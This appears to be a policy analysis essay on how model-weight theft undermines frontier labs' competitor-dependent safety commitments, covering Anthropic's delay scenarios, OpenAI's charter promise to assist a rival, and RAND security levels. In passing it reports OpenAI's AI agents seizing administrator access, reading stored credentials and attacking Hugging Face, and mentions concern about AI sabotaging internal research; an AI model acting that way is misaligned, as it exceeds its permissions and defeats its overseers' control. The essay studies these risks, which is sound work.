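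The required safety argument also covers theft. For highly capable models, the industry recommendations call for a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make anyone, including the teams of leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this probably needs security of about SL4, one level below the top of RAND's scale. If Anthropic is ahead and its security is weaker than that, the appendix requires it to wait while it improves its security.

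The promise to delay is a strength when it applies before Anthropic trains the dangerous model, because a thief then has no finished weights to take. If Anthropic has already trained the model, the weights stay on the company's servers during the delay while the security work continues. Anthropic also lists steps in the policy that it will take on its own. These include research into ambitious forms of security, better monitoring of internal work and several other measures, but not SL4 at this threshold. Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve the older ASL-3 protections, but since May 2025 these have not covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers at that level came mainly from sources other than stolen weights.

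### How the first promise works when someone has a copy

Suppose Anthropic trains a highly capable model, sees that its closest competitor is a year away from building one, and begins a delay. A rival then copies the weights. That rival may not have "developed" such a model, because developing a model usually means training it, and the rival only copied a file. On this literal reading, Anthropic could still have clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, even if it knew that a competitor already had one.

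The literal reading defeats the purpose of the promise. Anthropic wants to delay when doing so lowers the risk to the world, and a rival running a stolen copy adds to that risk in much the same way as one that trained its own model. The difference may also be short-lived, because a rival with enough computing power could use the copy to help build its next model, which it would certainly have developed itself. Some thieves might not count as "competitors", such as an intelligence agency that ran the model for its own purposes and never sold anything.

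The wording about when the delay ends partly avoids this problem, because it refers to Anthropic's lead, which a rival can reduce without developing anything. If Anthropic learned of the theft and stopped believing it had a significant lead, its duty to delay would end. But the test is what Anthropic believes, and there are four possible combinations of that belief with the facts.

| | Anthropic suspects nothing | Anthropic comes to believe its lead is gone |
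|---|---|---|
| **No rival has a copy** | The delay continues, and the lead is as long as Anthropic thinks | The delay can end although the lead is real |
| **A rival has a copy** | The delay continues although the true lead is shorter | The delay can end, for a good reason |

In the bottom-left case, a hidden theft, Anthropic keeps its promise exactly and goes on waiting because it believes it is ahead. A rival, however, has the dangerous model and perhaps none of the safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic wanted to avoid when it stopped promising to pause unconditionally. The delay still keeps Anthropic's own copy from causing harm and gives its researchers time, but it no longer removes most of the danger, and nothing in the policy would lead Anthropic to reconsider.

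The top-right case does damage without any theft. Suppose the security team finds that someone entered a server holding the weights and cannot tell whether the file left the building. The policy doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be before it "no longer believes" in its lead, so executives could disagree about whether a 20% chance of theft is enough. The company would also have a commercial reason to take the suspicion seriously, because ending the delay would let it sell the model. Further investigation would hardly settle the question, since a skilled thief would leave no traces either.

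Anthropic's promise to delay requires clear evidence that no rival has the model, which means clear evidence that nobody has copied it. Anthropic could have good reasons to think a theft unlikely, such as strong defences and months of clean records, but SL5 protection is not yet possible and a top state's best operation might get through. If Anthropic demanded proof that no theft had occurred, the promise would never apply, but if it ignored the possibility of theft, the promise would apply on the basis of a lead that might not exist. The wording works only if Anthropic decides in advance how much risk of theft is compatible with "clear evidence", and it has not published such a figure.

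Anthropic places some checks on decisions that rely on comparisons with competitors. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly because others pose similar dangers, it must describe what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards in one of its regular risk reports. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must join the executives in approving the report. These steps would make it harder for Anthropic to end a delay by citing a rumour that suits it.

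A suspected theft would strain those checks, though, because the best evidence might come from a government agency and be classified. Anthropic may remove such material from the public report to comply with national security restrictions. Outside reviewers see far more than the public does, but the policy allows redactions even for them where the law forbids disclosure. Outsiders might learn that Anthropic no longer believed it was ahead without being able to check why.

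### When competitors are careful too

The second scenario applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, "as far as we can tell", and delay its own models if it needs time to do so.

Here too, one exception cancels the promise, so if four competitors have excellent safeguards and a fifth has poor ones, Anthropic has no duty under this scenario to match the four. The condition makes sense as a response to the race, because no company wants to be overtaken by a careless rival while it is being careful. But as more companies reach the frontier, it becomes less likely that all of them are careful.

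A thief with a hidden copy would be a fifth competitor that Anthropic didn't know about. Anthropic could examine the competitors it knew of, conclude correctly that their safeguards were strong, and delay to match them, while the thief ran the same kind of model with no safeguards. A copy stolen from OpenAI or Google would also break the condition, and Anthropic would be even less likely to learn about it. Taking the word "developed" literally would have the opposite effect here, because Anthropic would still have to match its careful competitors after it found out about the thief.

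This failure seems less serious than the one in the first scenario. Anthropic has to delay only until its safeguards are as good as those its competitors already have. Being wrong leads to a catch-up period rather than the open-ended use of a lead.

The third scenario, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", doesn't depend on who is ahead. If a competitor introduces a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it with similar or less effort, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to reach that standard. It does not promise to delay its models in the meantime. A hidden theft would not weaken this commitment. The commitment could also make theft less likely, because better protection for model weights counts as a safeguard, so Anthropic would try to match a competitor that had it.

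The most likely situation may lie between the first two scenarios. Suppose several companies are nearly level and at least one of Anthropic's competitors is careless, which is one of the situations Shlegeris warned about. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead, and the second does not apply because not all of its competitors are careful. The third requires effort but no delay, so Appendix A does not oblige Anthropic to stop in this situation.

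Anthropic calls the commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and admits that in many cases it will lack the information to decide whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. Since April 2026, the appendix has stated that Anthropic may hold back models in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" a pause even where no scenario requires one. Anthropic said this clarified a freedom it already had.

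Anthropic used that freedom for the six-week delay it announced in November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the delay was partly to improve the protection of its model weights, and that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. The decision shows that the company will sometimes wait when the appendix doesn't force it to. But because it has no duty to pause, it could decide otherwise next time.

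### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, approaches the problem from the other side. Under the version of April 2025, OpenAI's safeguards apply by default, whoever is ahead. If another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. (OpenAI's older promise to stop competing with a project close to advanced AI, and assist it, is a separate commitment.)

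Anthropic and OpenAI treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. If Anthropic can't tell whether a rival is close, the first scenario does not apply, so the appendix requires no delay. OpenAI leaves its safeguards unchanged when it can't tell what a rival has. Suspected theft might be enough to end Anthropic's delay, but it would not meet OpenAI's standard of rigorous confirmation.

The drawback of that standard is that OpenAI's clause would almost never apply to a secret copy. A public release is easy to confirm, because anyone can use the model and test its safeguards. A rival that steals a model and uses it only in its own data centres releases nothing, so OpenAI's requirements would stay the same for as long as the theft remained secret. If the rival later put the stolen model on the market without safeguards, the clause could apply, but the rival might already have been using the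 model for research for months.

Not knowing whether anyone else has the model does less harm to OpenAI than it would to a company that pauses for a long time because it believes nobody else has it. OpenAI's clause concerns the level of protection on its own models, and a company that keeps strong protection for longer than its competitors' conduct warrants mostly loses money and convenience. The danger is greater where the safeguards themselves slow development, as they can at the highest capability level in OpenAI's framework, which requires protection during development as well as before release.

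Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has a looser condition. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do much less good if only one company adopts them. It adds that its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. The framework does not specify an event that would trigger this condition, or a procedure for confirming that one has occurred. Both companies revise these documents regularly, so the 2025 wording may change.

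Google DeepMind's reasoning fits the protection of weights especially well. If three companies have equally capable models, a spy will target the one that is easiest to steal. The two companies with excellent security will then have spent a great deal without keeping the capability from the spy's government. But the condition doesn't address a secret theft that has already happened. Google would check other developers' published policies to see what they had adopted, and a thief's hidden use of a model would not appear in any of them. Nothing would change automatically, although Google would have kept enough discretion to change its mind if it discovered the theft.

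### Objections and Anthropic's answer

The most common complaint about version 3.0 is that Anthropic broke a promise just as it was becoming expensive to keep. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the new policy among reasons to doubt the company, calling it a retreat from unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos and the company's refusal to sell to businesses based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these had cost Anthropic a great deal. They are good evidence of the company's intentions up to now, but they don't restore the commitments Calvin said it had retreated from.

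Critics have also asked whether a promise that depends on others will ever have to be kept. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic offer to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them never would. This objection applies well to the second scenario, where a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise, but less to the first, where Anthropic would have to wait alone. The problem in the first scenario is that outsiders cannot check the condition. Tech Trenches makes this point about the November delay, noting that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. In Appendix A, Anthropic would also judge its own lead.

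In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October prospectus that Anthropic would not pace the frontier by itself and that it wanted the whole industry to move together, except on admitting outside evaluators. The November delay qualifies this only slightly. The same prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to guard against the theft of weights, so Anthropic was willing to stop alone for weeks, but there is no sign that it would do so for a year.

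Anthropic argues that the old promise had become unrealistic. If it had kept the promise and reached a level where it could not build the safeguards alone, it would have had to stop indefinitely while others continued, or define the safeguards so loosely that it could claim to meet them. The company says in its announcement that loosening the definition would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. It preferred to change the rules openly before reaching that point, with commitments it could keep and regular reports on how far its safeguards fell short of what it recommended for everyone. On this view, a conditional promise that a company means to keep is better than an absolute one it expects to reinterpret under pressure.

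That is a fair argument against the exact terms of 2023, and hidden theft strengthens it somewhat, since an absolute pause would also continue while a thief used the stolen model. But the older kind of promise had an advantage that the debate about sincerity tends to overlook. To follow it, Anthropic needed to know only what its own models could do and whether its own safeguards were in place. Both questions turned out to be hard to answer, but the evidence was inside the company, where employees and outside evaluators could examine it. If the weights were poorly protected, Anthropic had to fix that before going further, whether or not anyone had stolen them. Under the first scenario of Appendix A, the same duty depends on Anthropic having a lead, and the evidence of whether it does may be in a rival's private data centre.

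## The case for promising to stop and assist another developer

Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if the company already has a lead, but a promise OpenAI made in 2018 could create one. In its charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI promised that under certain conditions it would stop competing with another developer and help it instead. If the second-placed developer joins the first, the combined project's closest rival is the third-placed developer, and the project can spend the extra time on safety work.

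### The promise

OpenAI first published its charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who has traced changes in the company's wording. The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the company would consider it fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this.

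OpenAI's promise to assist another developer follows from its mission. It feared that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

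OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or say who would judge whether a project was either. It also did not say what assisting would involve. Assisting could mean lending researchers, handing over chips, sharing models or merging with the other developer, and each carries a different risk of theft.

### How joining forces makes a lead

Suppose developer A has the best model, B is one month behind and C is eight months behind. If A pauses, B catches up after about a month. If B stops competing and helps A, the nearest competitor is C, so A has eight months for safety work even though no model has improved. B's researchers and chips can also do some of that work.

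The leading American companies are so close together that if OpenAI had joined Anthropic, Google would still have been right behind them, and the merged project would have gained very little time. A merger could in principle gain the six to eight months by which these companies lead China, but only if all of them combined. Anthropic's own commitments on competitors include no offer to assist anyone. A government could force the others to join, as the American government does in one version of the scenario AI 2027.

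OpenAI also did not require the combined project to use its lead for safety. It relied on choosing a partner that would want to do so, though it could write that requirement into the agreement.

### Whether the promise still stands

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles*, in which its chief executive, Altman (2026), set out five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to stop and assist is not among them. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not commit OpenAI to giving way to any of them. Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named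 the same five principles as the guide to its work.

But OpenAI did not withdraw the charter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, found in September that the charter, including the promise, was still on the company's website.

OpenAI has a legal reason to keep its charter public. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public mission, which the original nonprofit controls. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the corporation would publish the charter, which describes "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) goes further and lists the corporation's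 use of the charter's principles among the commitments that Delaware secured. Not For Private Gain counts the promise to stop and assist among those that survived the restructuring.

The promise is therefore still formally in force, but OpenAI shows little sign of preparing to act on it. A duty to publish a promise is easier to enforce than a duty to keep it, particularly when the promise depends on undefined terms and a future agreement. The California memorandum also does not settle whether OpenAI may reword the charter. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in its first annual report on its mission whether it remained committed to the promise and how it had prepared to keep it. The request was reasonable, since Altman had promised in April to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". If OpenAI has dropped the promise, it should have told the public.

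The decision would fall mostly to people who sit on the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its corporation. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, the only directors among the nonprofit's 11 who are not also on the corporation's board are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests. If stopping to help a competitor counts as a safety issue, they could approve it even at great cost to shareholders. OpenAI has not published its definition of such issues, so outsiders don't know whether it would count. A sale of the corporation's main assets would also need the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit would have to give California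 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

### Whether the condition has been met

Some critics think OpenAI should already have stopped. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises one such argument. It holds that AGI was near enough to meet the charter's typical trigger, because Altman's forecasts had shortened to roughly two years, and that another developer was closer to AGI, because OpenAI's main models trailed Anthropic's and Google's on public leaderboards.

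The first premise became stronger during 2026. Not For Private Gain noted that by September, Altman was saying in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. But his forecast was about OpenAI's own system, and the charter's commitment applies only if another project comes close *before* OpenAI does. A company that expects to succeed within months can reasonably claim that it isn't behind.

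The second premise is weaker, because the order of the leading companies changes with the month and the test. Epoch AI's May figures showed OpenAI ahead, but not by a clear margin. The critics' stronger argument is that the promise has become hard to apply. Several developers could now each have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI has given no rule for choosing between them or for deciding who is ahead when scores are nearly equal.

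OpenAI could also deny that any competitor is careful enough to deserve its help, but its own record makes that awkward. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state's attorney general alleges that July's attack on Hugging Face resulted from a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and has promised stronger safeguards. If the allegation is true, the world would gain more if OpenAI made way for a more careful developer, but OpenAI is also less likely to do so.

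OpenAI's leaders have since given a reason of principle against a merger. In remarks quoted in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman warned that one person or company might use an extremely powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, credit competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. This worry dates back to the charter, in which OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI now proposes shared safety standards and has called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. These would leave several developers in place, but they need far wider agreement than a merger between two companies.

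Even modest cooperation has proved difficult. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported that in September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a contract to test each other's commercial models through the ordinary customer interface, without keeping the data. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported that the deal had fallen through after reaching the contracts stage. Competition law is another obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a suit by four consumers who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, based on the companies' public statements. If public remarks about the pace of development can lead to a lawsuit, an agreement by one leading company to stop competing with another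 would almost certainly lead to one.

### When a rival already has the model

Now suppose that C secretly copied A's best model a month before B joined A. A and B believe that their merger has given them an eight-month lead. Their true lead may be no greater than A's lead over B was before the merger, because C, which was a more dangerous competitor than B all along, is still in the race.

The merger also removes an unplanned safeguard. If A had paused alone because it overestimated its lead, B would have kept working and might have stayed level with C. Once B has joined A, a pause stops both. C could then pass the only two developers that cared enough about safety to combine. B could not quickly resume its programme after giving its chips and researchers to A. The agreement could let B keep its latest model, a small team and the right to start again if C turned out to have a copy, but B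 would use that right only if someone discovered the theft.

Sharing a model can make the next theft easier. Suppose the yearly chance of an unnoticed theft is 10% at company A and 20% at company B, and the two are independent. If both companies store A's model, the chance that it is stolen from at least one of them is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. A's better security no longer protects the model, because the thief can go to B. If the model stays on A's servers, the risk remains closer to 10%. B's staff will still need some access, though, and any of them could be a spy or have a compromised laptop.

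A partner may also have an intruder in its network that it has not noticed. Not For Private Gain reports that in July, OpenAI's own AI agents gained administrator access to its internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, and that the company took a week to realise its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that OpenAI later admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Although the agents were not stealing weights for a rival, a company that is slow to notice its own agents with stolen credentials might also miss a skilled foreign intelligence service, and connecting its network to a partner's would expose the partner too.

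Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make the weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A developer that stopped to assist Anthropic would have to work outside those clusters, or Anthropic would have to give more people access to them.

### Assisting a thief

OpenAI promised to help an acceptable project that gets close to AGI first, but a developer could get there by stealing a model. If a company copied a leading model and sold it as its own, it would seem to have made remarkable progress. The model might also do well on safety tests, because its original owner had trained it to refuse dangerous requests and that training is part of the weights. OpenAI could end up giving its chips and staff to a company that had stolen its model.

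Assisting a thief is probably the least likely of the failures. A thief that sells a stolen model risks having the owner recognise it, and one that keeps the model hidden wouldn't look close enough to AGI to be offered help. OpenAI would presumably not regard a foreign intelligence service as value-aligned. It could also check a partner's training records before agreeing to help. A developer that trained its own model should have the data, intermediate versions and records of failed experiments, which a thief would have to forge.

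### What a merger still gains

Some of the benefits remain even if C steals the model, because C still has only its own computing power. If A and B have equal amounts, the merged project has twice as much as A had alone and can run twice as many copies of the stolen model. The merger puts more of their country's chips under a developer that intends to be careful, though it does not increase the country's total.

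A also no longer has to rush its releases to stay ahead of B, whether or not C has a copy. And B stops being a separate target for theft. In the illustration, a thief had a 28% chance of stealing a leading model from A or B before the merger. If B deletes its models and A never lets its own leave its servers, the chance falls to about 10%.

Only a pause depends on how far behind C is; these benefits do not. The merged project could therefore give all of B's chips to safety research and keep developing new models with as many chips as A had before. It would do less safety research than if it stopped development and used A's chips for safety too, but it would still be making progress on new models if C turned out to have the model.

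## The case for securing the weights before relying on a lead

Spending a lead, delaying while ahead and merging with a competitor all work best if the leader's model stays on the leader's servers. If a rival can copy the weights, it can erase much of the lead whenever it likes. People who put security first therefore think a developer should protect its most important models before it plans around a lead.

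### The early argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in Situational Awareness (2024). He wrote that if China stole a model on the verge of automating AI research, the American lead "would vanish" and both countries would race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. China might skip safety precautions to get there first, and even if the United States narrowly won, it would have to take enormous risks to keep up.

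He thought protecting a model against states would take years, because the work needs new hardware and differently designed data centres. A developer that started late would have to either press ahead with a model it could not protect, which would amount to giving the model to China, or wait for a crash security programme and perhaps lose its lead.

Aschenbrenner also answered the complaint that strict security slows research. A company that accepted a 10% slowdown alone might fall behind its competitors. But if every American company accepted it, the country would keep the lead it built while working at 90% of full speed, which he thought clearly better than having everything stolen. He expected the government to demand tight security eventually, and thought companies would lose less time if they introduced it gradually.

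Theft can also undo the safety work that a lead is supposed to allow time for, because a leader could spend months making its model trustworthy and a thief could then strip out the results. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024), who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on Anthropic's security team, reports that his research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. He adds that a group willing to steal a model is unlikely to be careful with it.

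### Who each security level should stop

How much protection a developer needs depends on who wants the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by a team led by the information scientist Sella Nevo, defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop. The team interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and hidden devices.

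| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the protection it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access for fewer people, through software that makes copying harder |
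| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND's SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much the attacking state wants the model. SL4 is meant to stop operations that attackers can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to stop the handful that are top priorities for the most capable states.

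Each security level includes the protections of the levels below it. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, since even excellent software won't stop a thief who bribes an engineer.

Some measures can help even after an intruder gets in. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a developer can slow a theft by installing hardware that limits how fast data leaves the servers holding them. A thief can copy a two-terabyte file in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but needs about 230 days at 100 kilobytes per second, which gives the developer far more time to notice. Some of the experts thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called it ineffective and said it would severely disrupt legitimate use.

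The experts disagreed even more about the top levels in general. Some believed SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore much rougher standards than SL1 and SL2, on which the experts largely agreed.

### Why SL5 takes years

In 2024 RAND judged that ready-made products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. It recommended a new kind of hardware that would hold the weights and let other computers use the model without being able to copy it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still ranked building such a device among the ten most important tasks in the field, and ranked confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it, even higher. RAND's experts had thought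 confidential computing feasible in the near term.

Nevo is also a senior author of that paper. Three of its 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring the company business. The disclosure mentions testing, auditing and standards but not new hardware, so this conflict gives little reason to doubt that the device is still missing.

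The most detailed plan for reaching SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, prepare for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

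Their first draft covers the parts that take longest. Chip makers need years to add security features, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and commercial designs generally don't account for physical attacks. The buildings need shielding to contain stray signals that could leak information. Staff need thorough vetting, and the Task Force is unsure whether a private company can do this well enough without the government.

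The Task Force would cut the whole research network off from the outside world and keep the weights in smaller enclaves within it, each in a single building. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves by carrying encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

Cost is another obstacle. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and took RAND's early work to suggest the research could last five years. He admitted he could not judge either figure well. He thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and perhaps a few to SL4, but that a company that paid for SL5 on its own would be at a disadvantage. Gekker and colleagues also want public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially.

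This is largely why Nevo and Ladish both thought developers were behind on security. Nevo's team at RAND warned that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would need investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". In an interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo stressed that the main concern was future models.

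Ladish was more hopeful about the technical work. Unlike alignment, he said, security needs no new fundamental science, and Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people in two years. But money might not be enough without government help. An unnamed security expert cited by Aschenbrenner estimated that, even after a private crash programme, an advanced model's weights could probably still be stolen if China made this its top priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10%.

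### Where developers stand in 2026

Outsiders cannot tell exactly how well AI companies protect their weights. In early 2024, Ladish made an informed guess that most were between SL2 and SL3. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its public list of safety goals, omits details of the company's current protections to avoid helping attackers. That is sensible, but it means the public has to judge the company mostly by its commitments.

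It is safe to assume that no developer has reached SL5. The Task Force's draft treats SL5 as something companies still have to build, and its contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic. They don't necessarily endorse all of it.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated and state-backed insiders from the threats its ASL-3 protections cover, widening an earlier exclusion that applied only to "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". ASL-3 is therefore weaker on insiders than RAND's SL3, whose definition includes insider threats.

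The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. For biological and chemical weapons at that level, the company worried mainly that many people would get a model without safeguards, and it thought this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks (tricks for bypassing the safeguards) than through theft. It judged that the few employees who could steal the model added little to that risk. For AI research, it worried mainly that its own AI systems might sabotage work inside the company.

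These are reasonable grounds for deciding how to prevent those disasters, but neither concerns a foreign rival that wants to catch up. One employee working for such a rival could erase much of a lead without giving the public access to the model.

For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security of about SL4, along with controls that stop even a malicious insider with the highest level of access from causing a catastrophe. These controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights.

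Anthropic's commitments at this level are less specific. It promises to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on ambitious, possibly unconventional ways to protect weights against the best-resourced attackers. It had chosen two and begun work on them by April 2026. It also plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. These measures, and the isolated clusters it now uses for sensitive models, are real steps towards better security, but they don't amount to a promise to reach SL4.

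SL4 may also be too low. RAND defines it as security against a state's more routine operations. Thiergart and colleagues argue that the models of a company approaching fully automated AI research would be valuable enough for states to make stealing them a priority, and they give this as a main reason to build SL5.

### Waiting to train the model

The strictest plan that follows from this argument is for a company to wait to train a dangerous model until it can protect the weights. The protection has to be ready before training starts, because a thief can copy the weights of a partly trained model. Anthropic's older, unconditional promise was similar, although it never required SL5 for every dangerous model.

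Like that promise, the plan works without an estimate of the lead, and a thief has no finished weights to take while the developer waits. But the developer has to predict its next model's capabilities, which is hard. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer in its testing, so that the company would notice a dangerous capability before a model reached it. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that figure with more general requirements, explaining that testing methods were not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. A developer following the strict plan would have to stop well short of the estimated danger point, and might wait longer than necessary.

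The wait also uses up the lead. If the protection takes *S* months and the developer could otherwise train the model in *T* months, the developer has to wait *S* − *T* months whenever *S* is larger than *T*. If its rival keeps its pace, a lead of *L* months shrinks to about *L* − (*S* − *T*). For example, if a developer has an eight-month lead, the dangerous model is 12 months away, and the protection takes 15 months, the developer waits three months and has five months of lead left. If the protection takes 24 months, the rival could be four months ahead by the time the developer starts training. Each month the developer cuts from the security work saves a month of lead.

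By late 2026, this calculation looked unfavorable to waiting for SL5. Anthropic had already told investors that it had reached its threshold for highly capable models. The Task Force's earliest target for SL5 was more than a year away, much longer than the measured gap between the United States and China. ChinaTalk's higher estimate of the gap, which assumes that China could not follow the United States, allows a little more time, but not enough to rely on. A company that waited alone would also be overtaken by its American competitors long before that target date. Waiting for SL4 might be feasible if the work is already well advanced, but waiting for SL5 would probably require an agreement that also slowed competitors.

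### The cost in speed and safety research

Strict security also slows a developer after it starts training. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels do. Some of its experts wanted to give at most a few dozen people direct access to the weights, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or impractical.

If strict security slows the leader by 10% and the rival keeps its pace, the leader loses about 1.2 months of lead a year. If a theft would take seven months off an eight-month lead, strict security prevents more loss of lead than it causes, on average, when it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than 1.2 ÷ 7, or about 17 percentage points. If it slows the leader by 30%, it has to reduce the chance by more than about 51 points. Aschenbrenner's 10% example is therefore much easier to defend than a system that delays every experiment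 with approvals.

These averages leave out one advantage of security. The leader can see how much time its precautions take and shorten its plans to match, but it cannot adjust for a theft it doesn't know about.

The slowdown may hurt safety research more than other work. Much of that research involves testing the strongest models, retraining them and examining their internal workings, which requires close access to the weights. In the Task Force's design, this work happens inside the enclaves, where staff can run only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed. If the rules made safety research a quarter slower, researchers would complete only six months' worth of work in an eight-month pause. Better tools could recover some of the loss, for instance by letting more researchers study a model through an interface that makes copying difficult.

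### Copies already taken

New defences do nothing about a copy that a rival has already made. They may make a hidden theft more misleading, because executives who have just invested heavily in security are likely to be more confident in their estimate of the lead.

Passing a security audit doesn't rule out an earlier theft. An audit normally checks whether a company follows a standard, and a test attack shows whether a particular team can get in now. Neither shows whether anyone got in last year. RAND lists compliance with standards separately from "compromise assessment", which means searching a company's systems for signs of a current or past intruder. It also notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

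Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has already copied its model, then runs a search that would catch half of such thefts and finds nothing. The chance falls to (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.5), or about 11%. An audit that looks only at current defences could not find a past theft, so passing one instead would leave the chance at 20%.

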